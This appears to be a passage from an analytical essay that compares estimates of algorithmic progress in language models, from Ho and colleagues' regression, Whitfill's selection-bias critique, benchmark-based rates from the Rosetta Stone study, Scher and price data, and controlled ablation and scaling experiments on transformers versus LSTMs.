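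Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of this model. They tested each version by fitting it to all the language models but one, predicting the result for the one left out, and repeating this for every language model. Their preferred version has separate values of A and B for each text collection but the same exponents and rates of progress for all three. It omits E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data, and explains about 91% of the variation in the held-out results. Another version predicted very slightly better, but it needed two more parameters and gave a separate rate of progress for each collection.

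The preferred version gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. Erdil and Besiroglu's earlier regression on image classifiers gave a similar estimate of nine months, with an interval of 4 to 25. Hernandez and Brown's estimate for the same data set of photographs was 16 months, which is much longer but falls within that interval.

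These intervals cover very different compute savings. Over nine years, a halving time of 14.3 months cuts the compute needed by a factor of about 190, and one of 4.5 months cuts it by a factor of about 17 million.

Ho and colleagues' best-known estimate is that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. This total seems to rest on the pooled estimate, since 8.4 months per halving would give only about 7,400-fold over nine years. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so algorithms supplied somewhat more than a third of the growth in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude. Ho and colleagues call the 22,000-fold figure a naive extrapolation. Their data include no pair of models with a saving of even 10,000-fold, and they warn that some innovations may help only at large scale while others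 stop helping there. Other researchers have since re-examined the total with controlled training experiments.

### The transformer as a one-off factor

A smooth exponential in Y cannot represent a sudden improvement, so Ho and colleagues fitted a version that multiplies the predicted loss by a constant between 0 and 1 if the model is a transformer. Using 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly earlier recurrent networks, they estimated that the architecture lowers the loss by 4.6%, with an interval of 3% to 7%.

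They then calculated that an older architecture would need 7.2 times as much compute to achieve the same reduction, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. This multiple is the transformer's compute-equivalent gain. A 4.6% reduction takes so much compute because the loss falls slowly with scale in their data. If both exponents were 0.04, roughly the value they fitted for data, lowering the loss by 4.6% would require 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much data, and so ten times as much compute. On their central estimate, the transformer accounts for about a fifth of all algorithmic gains over the nine years, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

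The transformer was thus worth about 2.8 halvings, but the equation assumes that it reduces the loss by the same percentage at every scale. Its compute-equivalent gain therefore hardly varies, from 6.6-fold for a run of 10^22 FLOP to 7.2-fold for one of 10^25. If the transformer's real advantage were small in small models and very large in big ones, this equation could give only a figure in between. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents differ or change over time, so that newer methods could gain more from scale. Those versions predicted the held-out results almost as well as the preferred one, typically explaining 88–91% of the variation, so the published results do not clearly favour either kind of equation.

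The 7.2-fold gain is also far below the 61-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured on translation. Their comparison includes everything else that improved between 2014 and 2017. The form of the test could also matter, because Ho and colleagues did not control for how much preceding text each model could use, and transformers may be better at using long passages than the networks they replaced.

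### Why the year and the compute are hard to separate

A regression has to divide each year's improvement between better algorithms and more compute, and both have risen together. Suppose physical compute grew fourfold a year, the loss fell by the same percentage each year, and every model followed the trend exactly. Three different splits would then fit the data perfectly. If a fourfold increase in compute explains the whole yearly fall, algorithms contributed nothing. If it explains half, algorithms contributed as much as another fourfold increase a year, a halving time of six months. If it explains a quarter, they contributed as much as three such increases, or 64-fold, and the halving time is two months.

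Telling them apart requires models that depart from the trend, such as a recent model trained with little compute or an old one trained with a lot, and few exist. In an online discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a reply on behalf of the vision study said that more of these models would help substantially, but that training them for this purpose has its own problem. Techniques designed for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down, and few researchers work on making small runs efficient. A new small model may therefore make algorithmic progress look slower than it is at the frontier.

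Another difficulty, which Whitfill (2025) raises in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, is that differences in compute between models from the same year are not accidental. An AI company can test its algorithms in small experiments before deciding how large a model to train. Ho and colleagues' equation assumes that every developer in a given year has the same algorithms, so it omits any advantage one developer has over another.

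Whitfill considers the case of data alone. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement in loss at a fixed amount of data, divided by the exponent β, which measures the improvement from more data. If companies with better algorithms also use more text, the regression attributes some of the algorithms' effect to the text, so the estimate of β is too high and the estimated rate too low. If those companies instead collect less text because they can win without more, β is underestimated and the rate overestimated. Whitfill finds both possibilities plausible.

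The error could be large. Whitfill simulated results using the real publication dates and data sizes from Ho and colleagues' data set, assuming that effective data truly doubles every 18 months. The regression gave a doubling time of about four years when algorithm quality and data size had a correlation of 0.5. It gave nine months when the correlation was −0.5. He cautions that the size of the error depends on how much he assumed algorithms differ between developers.

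To estimate the direction of the error, Whitfill compares two values of the exponent β. Experiments that vary the amount of data while holding the algorithm fixed, and so avoid the problem, give a β of about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. If the rest of their estimate is right, they have overstated the rate of progress roughly ninefold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate and says the two exponents could differ for many other reasons.

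If the true rate were one-ninth of the estimate, the halving time would lengthen from 8.4 months to more than six years. The 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about threefold, because dividing a growth rate by nine means taking the ninth root of the total gain. Such a slow rate is hard to reconcile with the 61-fold saving on translation in three years, which Hernandez and Brown obtained without a regression.

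The gap between the exponents may also come from a difference in the scaling laws that wouldn't affect the halving times. The experiments' scaling law includes the irreducible loss E, while Ho and colleagues' preferred version leaves it out. If data can reduce only a tenth of the total loss, an exponent of 0.37 on that tenth looks like an exponent of about 0.04 on the total. The yearly improvement would also look ten times smaller, so the ratio between the improvement and the exponent, which sets the halving time, would stay the same. Ho and colleagues report that leaving out E made no practical difference to their halving times. They attribute the low exponent to the scale of the models in their data.

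The ninefold correction is therefore probably much too large, but the objection behind it is still valid and applies to nearly any estimate from published results. Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or using data from an event that changed developers' compute but not their algorithms. Epoch AI, where many of Ho's co-authors worked, has since acknowledged in *The least understood driver of AI progress* that existing estimates depend on limited observational data and "dubious statistical assumptions". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) still finds that estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude between sources.

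### An average, with or without jumps

Neither kind of study gives much evidence that the rate was constant. In the AlexNet series, efficiency improved 2.6-fold in the two and a half years between GoogLeNet and MobileNet, which means the required compute halved every 23 months. Efficiency then nearly doubled in under three months with ShuffleNet. The 16-month figure is based on only six record-setting models in seven years, so it depends heavily on the first and last.

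Ho and colleagues let the rate change once, at the start of a chosen year between 2016 and 2020. Progress was faster after the change for every year they tried. The difference was large for 2017, the year of the transformer, and usually slight for the other years. They concluded that there was no strong evidence of a drastic acceleration, but that they had too little data to detect a modest one. They also estimated how fast older architectures had improved by leaving out all the transformers. The central estimate was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −30.6 to 34.8 months, so they could not establish that those architectures had improved.

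Both designs can estimate an average rate over the period, but quite different histories can produce the same average. Halving the compute needed every 8.4 months for nine years reduces it about 7,400-fold. So does halving it every 10.8 months, combined with a single 7.2-fold reduction when the transformer arrived. Over the following nine years, the forecast would be another 7,400-fold reduction if the rate was steady, but only about 1,000-fold if part of the earlier progress was a jump that does not recur.

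## Rates inferred from recent models' benchmark scores and prices

Ho and colleagues' data on language models end in 2023, and their halving time of about eight months is based on how well models predict text. Developers now judge models mainly by benchmarks, standard sets of tasks in subjects such as mathematics and programming. Three analyses from late 2025 use benchmark scores to estimate more recent rates. Their best-known figures are about 3×, 6× and 60× a year, or halving times of roughly seven, five and two months. Much of the spread arises because the analyses measure different things, and only the 6× estimate comes close to measuring what a forecast like Cotra's needs.

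### One capability scale for many benchmarks

Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. To follow progress for longer, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 38 of them. Anson Ho, Jean-Stanislas Denain and their co-authors collected 1,324 scores from 179 models and fitted the equation

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function σ keeps the score between 0 and 100%, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the fit can place all of them on one scale, including pairs with no benchmark in common. On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 (August 2025) has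 2.65.

A second equation separates compute from algorithms:

C = k × ln F + b

Ho, Denain and their co-authors modeled capability as k ln(F) + b, where F is training compute, k is the capability gained when compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Compute and algorithms have improved together, so they estimated k within families of models that one developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. Three families of Meta's LLaMA models gave an average k of 0.168. Using that value, they calculated b for each model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

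The estimate's weak point is k, which comes from 12 models built by a single company. The LLaMA 2 family has a k of 0.20 and implies progress of 4× a year, while LLaMA 3.1 has a k of 0.12 and implies 20×. A smaller k raises the estimate because compute explains less of the observed improvement, leaving more for algorithms, and because matching each unit of improvement takes more compute. Ho, Denain and their co-authors were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1× to 50× a year.

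Including models trained on the outputs of larger ones lowers the central estimate slightly, to 5×. Estimating k from all models at once gives 2.7×. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better algorithms, which makes compute look more useful than it is. An ordinary regression on compute and release date gives 20×.

### Matching an earlier model with less compute

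Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, measured the fall in compute more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that averages ten benchmarks into an index, and estimates of training compute from Epoch AI. For thresholds five points apart on the index, he found the first model to reach each threshold, then every later model that reached it with less compute than any before it. He fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these models' compute over time, and its slope gives the yearly reduction.

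Twelve capability levels had enough models to fit a line. Their rates ranged from 2× to about 30,000× a year, with a median of 16×, which is a halving about every three months. Scher also averaged the slopes, using weights he chose by judgement, and got 57×, which he rounded to 60×.

The higher figure depends heavily on one capability level. At 45 points on the index, Scher's trend line rests on six record-setting models from less than seven months of 2025, and it implies the 30,000-fold yearly reduction. Without that level, his other slopes and weights give a mean of about 25×, while the median hardly changes. His own forecast, which also took other studies into account, was about 20× over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

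Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and a co-author of the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that the result was largely due to two models, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3. He thought their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could match them with far less. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models. The weighted mean fell to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and Shah withdrew his objection.

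Shah still considered the method unreliable because the slopes varied so widely. He also thought it overstated progress, since newer models are more likely to have been tuned for the benchmarks or to have seen the questions during training. Training compute also leaves out the extra computation that reasoning models need for each use, because they write out long working before they answer. Even so, he agreed that 3× a year was too low for this kind of progress. He predicted that the least compute needed for a score of 65 would fall about 13-fold between September 2025 and September 2026, with an 80% interval of roughly 4- to 60-fold.

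Ho, Denain and their co-authors used much the same method to check their own estimate. Their results ranged from 2× to 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They describe how a short interval can produce an absurd rate, giving the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to more than 200 million-fold a year.

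### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

Scher distinguishes catch-up progress, which he measured, from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability. Frontier progress consists of efficiency gains that let the most capable models improve further. Forecasting when somebody will first train a transformative model requires the frontier rate, because there will be no earlier transformative model to match. The catch-up rate helps predict how soon afterwards developers with smaller budgets could train one.

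Catch-up can be faster for several reasons. A follower can use distillation, training its model on the outputs of a more capable one. It also knows that the goal is achievable and may know which methods worked. The first model to reach a level may have been inefficient, as Shah suspected of Grok 3, and an inefficient model is easier to improve on.

There are also reasons to expect fast progress at the frontier. Hernandez and Brown thought efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Scher adds that extra compute may bring diminishing returns at the frontier, in which case a modest algorithmic improvement would replace a very large amount of compute. The frontier rate could therefore exceed the catch-up rate, though Scher's data give no reason to treat the two as equal.

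Confusing them would greatly change a forecast. Suppose again that the gap in 2020 was 11 orders of magnitude and that physical compute grows 3.6× a year. If algorithms improve 6× a year, a developer could afford the training run after about eight years. If they improve 57× a year, it would take less than five years, so the run would be affordable before 2025.

Frontier progress is much harder to measure because it requires estimating how much compute older methods would have needed to reach today's best results, and nobody has trained such models. The Rosetta Stone method makes this estimate by assuming that capability keeps rising with compute at the rate k, so of the three headline figures, its 6× best matches the quantity Cotra's model takes as input. The method also assumes that better algorithms leave k unchanged, but its data were too sparse to test this. If newer methods gain more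 from each increase in compute, the share of compute they save depends on scale, and 6× applies only to part of the range.

### Falling prices for running models

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, studied the cost of running a finished model (inference), not training it. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged. The prices came from archived web pages covering April 2024 to November 2025. They then regressed the logarithm of this cost on benchmark score and date to estimate how much the price of achieving a fixed score fell each year.

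The main estimates use only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The price of reaching a given score fell by 5.3× a year on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and by 11.7× a year on a set of competition mathematics problems.

Prices also fall when companies accept smaller profits or chips become cheaper. To reduce the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so competition should keep their prices near cost. The yearly declines were 4.6× for the science questions and 4.7× for the mathematics. They divided these by 1.43 to allow for hardware costs falling 30% a year, which left 3.2× and 3.3×, with 90% intervals of about 1.5–6.8× and 1.4–7.9×. However, the title of the hardware source they cite refers to a 30% improvement in performance per dollar. That would mean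 dividing by 1.3 instead, which gives about 3.5× and 3.6×.

The choice of models affects the result more than that correction does. With every open-weight model included, the adjusted figures drop to 0.85× for science and 1.9× for mathematics. A factor below one means that hardware-adjusted prices rose. Gundlach and colleagues argue that the restricted sample is more relevant because buyers usually choose the cheapest model that is good enough. They also point out that developers have goals other than a low price on these benchmarks, such as speed.

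| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training compute for a given capability, estimated from the most capable models | 6× (1–50×) | about 5 months |
| Scher, median | Training compute needed to match an earlier model | 16× | 3 months |
| Scher, weighted mean | Training compute needed to match an earlier model | 57× | 2 months |
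| Gundlach and colleagues | Price of running an open-weight model at a given score, after allowing for hardware | 3.2–3.3× (1.4–7.9×) | about 7 months |

The price estimate differs from the rate Cotra needs. It measures catch-up, since it describes scores that earlier models had already reached. Meanwhile, the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose by 3× to 18× a year, as developers used bigger models and longer reasoning.

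It also concerns inference, which developers can make cheaper by spending more on training. They can train a small model on far more text than would be efficient for training alone, then save money each time a customer uses it. Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut inference compute tenfold. Inference prices can therefore fall while the training compute used to reach a given score stays the same or rises.

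Tadepalli nevertheless gives the price estimate half the weight in a combined rate of efficiency progress, and treats its similarity to the training rate as agreement between two measurements. That weighting makes more sense for Tadepalli's subject, an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems speed up AI research. Cheaper inference lets more AI researchers run on the same chips. But the price estimate doesn't measure how much compute it would take to train the first such system.

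### Sorting the gains into categories

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks it is a coincidence that Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time agrees with the 3× a year from prices and with a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, argues that each figure describes a different process. He attributes the price decline mainly to distillation. As the best models improve, developers can train small models on better outputs, and the small models reach scores that used to require large ones.

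He divides progress in language models since about 2018 into five categories:

- **Learning algorithms.** Apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen training settings, he estimates a total gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year.
- **Long context.** New methods let models work with much longer passages of text. He considers them important but has no figure for them.
- **Hardware-specific optimisation.** Engineers adapt programs to particular chips, for example by storing numbers with fewer digits.
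- **Data.** Developers filter text, pay experts to write examples and use existing models to generate training material.
- **Changes that are not efficiency gains.** These include training on human feedback, long reasoning, tools, and the ability to handle images.

If a forecaster counted only learning algorithms, a gain of 30% a year would mean a halving time of about 2.6 years, within the range Cotra assumed in 2020. The much faster rates therefore depend on what else forecasters include.

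Byrnes first estimated the gain from learning algorithms at 3–5×. He raised the estimate after a commenter listed many recent innovations that his main source had not tested. One was Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters, which the commenter said gave a twofold gain by itself. Hans Gundlach, who co-wrote both that source and the price study, replied that the source covered only the years up to mid-2023. The tenfold total is therefore a rough allowance for innovations that nobody has yet measured together.

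Another commenter disputed the last category, arguing that if training on human feedback or reasoning lets a small model match a larger one that lacks it, the reduction in compute can be measured like any other. This works only when some larger model could have reached the same score without that training, and the commenter's examples, such as advanced mathematics, were far beyond earlier models like GPT-3.

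### The double-counting argument

Amodei's 4× a year would compound to about 16,000× over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible for models that all descend from the transformer. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes hardware-specific gains that forecasters already count as growth in compute.

For example, a company's chips might perform 60% of the operations they are theoretically capable of. The company buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the share drops to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%, which they could reasonably call a 1.5× improvement. But a forecaster who multiplies the new number of chips by the usual 60% has already included that improvement, and counts it twice if they multiply by another 1.5× for algorithms. The same can happen when engineers adapt a model to new chips that calculate faster with less precise numbers.

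These gains don't reduce the number of operations that training requires, so they don't belong in a halving time for training compute. They also can't continue indefinitely, because a chip can't run above 100% of its capacity. A commenter on Byrnes's post collected published utilization figures that fit this account: 30% for a single chip in 2019, 46% for Google's PaLM model in 2022, and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024.

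The argument about size is weaker. Another commenter pointed out that Amodei was describing the current rate, not an average over seven years. Amodei cited an estimate of 1.68× a year from 2020 and thought progress had probably sped up significantly since. If the yearly gain had risen steadily from 1.68× to 4×, the total over seven years would be about 800×, far below the 16,000× that a constant 4× would give. Byrnes replies that Amodei also describes individual gains of about tenfold "every once in a while", and three of those would multiply to 1,000×. He settles on at least 3,000× as the total Amodei must have in mind. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much double counting Amodei's figure contains without his list of improvements.

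### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checks his categories against nanochat, a small language model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy put the cost of training at about $43,000 for GPT-2 and $73 for nanochat. The cost fell nearly 600-fold in seven years, halving about every nine months.

That is close to Ho and colleagues' eight months, but it is a halving time for money, not for training compute. Byrnes suggests the following split:

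600 ≈ 6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (hardware-specific optimisation) × 8 (data)

Only the 5× and 8× factors reduce the number of operations. Together they make a 40× reduction, or one halving every 16 months. Excluding the 8× from data leaves 5×, or one halving every three years. Only the hardware factor is based on a measured trend. Byrnes presents the rest as a plausible guess that he did not check in detail, and notes that anyone can download nanochat to check it.

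Nanochat is an example of catch-up, yet it shows far slower progress than Scher found. At 16× a year, the compute needed would have fallen more than 100 million-fold in seven years. The comparison is loose, because Scher's data start in 2023 and cover more capable models. Still, it is a reason not to project a rate from a two-year period over a whole decade.

### Better data as a source of progress

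Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters should treat data as a third source of improvement alongside compute and algorithms. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 has practically the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs vastly better, and he attributes the gain almost entirely to more data and data better matched to the skills benchmarks test. He draws mainly on his experience in the field and admits he has little detailed evidence. He proposes training both old and new designs on both old and new data to see whether the designs or the data made the difference.

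Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a small version of that experiment. They chose one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained combinations of designs and collections from scratch with up to 10^19 FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of what GPT-3 used. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks because the training texts differed, which would have made text prediction an unfair test.

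At the largest budget, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data helped as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, and switching to the 2025 design helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains were independent, together they would equal about a 44-fold increase. But Patel and Han measured a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. They call the gains mostly independent because adding the separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores at one budget. The joint figure suggests that the gains overlap considerably, or that noise in the scores distorts some of the estimates.

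A gain of 1.57× a year is a halving every 18 months, much slower than the other recent estimates. Patel and Han expect some improvements to work only at larger scale. They also point out that much research on model design made larger training runs possible, a benefit that savings on a small run don't measure. On the other hand, careful filtering may help large models less, since they have room to learn from poor text as well as good. The experiment started with GPT-2's design, so it excluded the earlier move to transformers. It also left out distillation, expert-written data and everything developers do after the initial training on text.

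Better data count as algorithmic progress under the definition used so far, because they reduce the compute needed for a given result. The source of the data determines whether a forecaster can project the gain forward. Most of the text collections that Patel and Han tested were drawn from the same archive of web pages. Better selection from that archive can make training more efficient, but only up to a point, and it adds no new text.

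Distillation raises a different problem because it requires a larger model to be trained first. Anson Ho's review for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT that kept 97% of BERT's capabilities and took about 3% of the compute to train. Measured as catch-up, this is a more than thirtyfold gain. But a developer starting with neither model would have to train both, using about 103% of BERT's training compute. Distillation therefore cannot explain a fall in the compute needed to reach a capability for the first time, unless a forecaster also counts the compute used to train the larger model. It can still help at the frontier when an existing model generates useful training material for a more capable successor.

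Distillation doesn't account for all the fast estimates either. The Rosetta Stone figure of 6× a year excludes models known to be distilled, although companies often don't disclose how they trained a model. Ho's own guess in the review, which includes training after the initial stage, is about 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He notes that at 10× a year, the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would produce about a million-fold gain, which seems far too much for two fairly similar designs. He thinks better data and gains that grow with scale both contribute, but is not convinced that they fully explain the measured rates.

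Data written by experts may be the hardest to include in a forecast. Millidge estimated that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply such data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers. This spending improves scores without adding to training compute, so comparing only scores and compute makes the improvement look like greater efficiency. The gain may also be confined to the skills the experts wrote examples for. To Millidge, the need for so much tailored data suggested that current models still lack a general ability to learn, which he took as a reason to expect human-level AI somewhat later.

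## What controlled training experiments show about where the gains come from

In a training experiment, researchers choose both the algorithm and the compute, so they can separate their effects, which regressions on published models tend to confuse. Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and their co-authors used such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to look for the sources of Ho and colleagues' 22,000-fold gain. They found only a fraction of it in small models, and they argue that most of the rest came from two changes whose benefits grow with compute. If so, part of what looks like a steady rate of discovery comes from larger compute budgets.

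### Swapping out one component at a time

The first experiments were ablations, which replace one component of a system and measure how much worse the system gets. The starting point was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and today's standard components. The experiments tested each version at several learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters, and measured the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3 on web text, the lowest loss that every version reached.

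| Component | Change | Gain on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Activation function, which transforms values inside each layer | GeLU to SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Encoding of each token's position in the text | Sinusoidal to rotary | 1.44× |
| Position of the normalisation step, which keeps values in a stable range | After each block to before it | 1.87× |
| Normalisation formula | LayerNorm to RMSNorm | 1.09× |
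| Learning-rate schedule | Between three common schedules | under 1.05× |
| Optimiser, the rule for adjusting parameters | SGD to AdamW | 1.67× |

None of these changes halves the compute on its own, and their combined gain is smaller than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors also built a "retro" transformer, close to the 2017 original, by reverting everything in the table except the optimiser. The separate gains multiply to 3.55×, but they measured the modern transformer as only 1.33× as efficient as the retro one. They then compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplying the separate gains gave a predicted gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×.

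They explain the shortfall with an analogy. A Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the rest of the car does not suit it. Similarly, an old component may look worse in a modern transformer than it was in its own time. This would be a problem for any forecaster who adds up published gains one innovation at a time. The size of the overlap is uncertain, though, because the 1.33× comes from lines fitted to models of several sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, much closer to the prediction.

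Some innovations were too hard to test in small models, so the estimates for these come from other studies. Mixture-of-experts networks, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, might add 2×. Better data might add up to 3×, and better ways of splitting text into tokens about 1.6×. Multiplied by the measured 7.9×, these gains come to about 76×, and 22,000× is still about 290 times larger.

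### A gain that grows with compute

The scaling experiments compared the LSTM with the two transformers at many sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to 20.5 million for the LSTMs and 29 million for the transformers. Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the irreducible loss, from every loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the remaining, reducible loss down to 3.4, the target used in the ablations, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5.

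The gap widens because the two losses fall at different speeds. In both kinds of network, the reducible loss R falls as a power of compute:

old method: R = p × C^(−a)

new method: R = q × C^(−b)

Here p and q are constants, and the exponents a and b determine how quickly the loss falls. Suppose the old method reaches some loss with compute C. The new method reaches the same loss with a smaller amount C′, for which q × C′^(−b) = p × C^(−a). Solving for C′ gives

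C′ = (q/p)^(1/b) × C^(a/b)

and the compute-equivalent gain is

C / C′ = (p/q)^(1/b) × C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is larger, the gain grows with C. The fitted values were a = 0.067 for the LSTM and b = 0.093 for the modern transformer, so the gain grows as C^0.28, nearly doubling with each tenfold increase in C. On the fitted lines, the LSTM needs about 100 times as much compute for the harder target as for the easier one. The gain should therefore grow by a factor of about 3.6 (100^0.28), which is consistent with the rise from 7.9× to 29×.

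Historical comparisons usually start from the compute of the newer model, since that is the model that was actually trained. As a function of that compute, the same gain grows as C′^(b/a − 1), or C′^0.39, which is a factor of 2.4 for every tenfold increase. Either way, a compute-equivalent gain depends on compute, so a single number means little without the scale at which it applies. Ho and colleagues' equation implies a gain of about 7× for the transformer at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates the gain at 77× for the training runs of 2017, and higher for later ones.

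The components that came after 2017 changed the slope much less. The retro transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern transformer's 0.093. Taken literally, that difference means that the modern components' advantage would double as compute grew by seven orders of magnitude, while the modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM would grow about 500-fold. Replacing AdamW with the older SGD optimiser also barely changed the slope, although it made training less stable.

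### The balance between model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget between model size and training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed in 2022 that developers should instead increase size and data about equally. Later researchers traced the error partly to Kaplan's team using small models and not counting some of their parameters.

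Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors did not test this change by training models. They took Chinchilla's equation for the loss as correct and calculated how much compute a developer wastes by following Kaplan's rule. Their formulas give the following:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Kaplan's rule | Chinchilla's rule | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
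| 10^22 | 41 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 5 billion parameters, 320 billion tokens | 3.4× |
| 10^24 | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 41 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 18× |

The two rules perform equally well at around 10^19 FLOP, and above that their performance diverges. Byrnes suggests that nobody corrected the mistake for two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a whole series of large runs. The calculation gives only a potential gain, because for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developers followed.

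### Rebuilding the historical total

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors extended their fitted lines to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget they take as typical of notable models in 2023. They included the 2× gain from mixture-of-experts but left out data and tokenisation as too uncertain, and got a total of 3,360×.

| Source of the gain | Factor at 2023 compute | Halvings | Share of halvings |
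|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows Kaplan's rule | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Later components and mixture-of-experts | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

Each share is a percentage of the total halvings, or equivalently of the logarithm of the total gain, because the factors multiply. Two changes account for 88% of the halvings. The Chinchilla row does not add to the total, however, because the experiments compared LSTMs with transformers that were well balanced. That comparison gives a gain of about 1,300× at this scale, which the calculation splits into 352× for the switch to transformers and 3.7× for Chinchilla. If developers had never followed Kaplan's rule, the switch to transformers would account for the full 1,300×.

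A 3,360-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1× a year, or a halving of compute about every 11 months. The remaining 6.5-fold gap to 22,000× could come from data, tokenisation, many small innovations or an error in the exponents. The comparison is only approximate, because Ho and colleagues' total covers only the nine years from 2014. Over that shorter period, 3,360× would be a halving every nine months, close to their estimate of eight.

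The regression and the experiments therefore roughly agree about the largest models but not about small ones. A developer who trained with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained about 20× from algorithms over the whole period. By the same paper's estimate, hardware improves about 32-fold in ten years, so better chips would have mattered more for that developer.

### The choice of reference algorithm

Scale dependence also means that the same models can show fast algorithmic progress or none, depending on the older method they are compared with. If a developer trained a modern mixture-of-experts transformer every year with a growing compute budget and never changed the algorithm, an LSTM would need an ever larger multiple of the developer's compute to match each new model. Gundlach, Fogelson and their co-authors calculate that this multiple grows by about 63% a year if budgets grow 4.1× a year,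 the historical rate for notable models. Measured against the LSTM, the developer would therefore show a halving time of 17 months with an unchanged algorithm.

The same series of models shows a constant 2× gain over a "dense" transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, and so no yearly progress by that measure. Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and calls it "super confusing" to count the growing advantage over LSTMs as new algorithmic improvement.

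Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time may include a good deal of this. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) estimates how much, using figures from an earlier version of the MIT paper. It finds that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew at its historical rate, but about every 13 months when compute was fixed at 10^18 FLOP. The fitted lines in the current version of the MIT paper imply a similar contrast for 2012 to 2023, with halving times of about 11 months at the historical growth of compute and 18 months at a fixed 10^18 FLOP. Even at fixed compute, most of the gain comes from the single switch to transformers, so neither figure measures a steady flow of discoveries.

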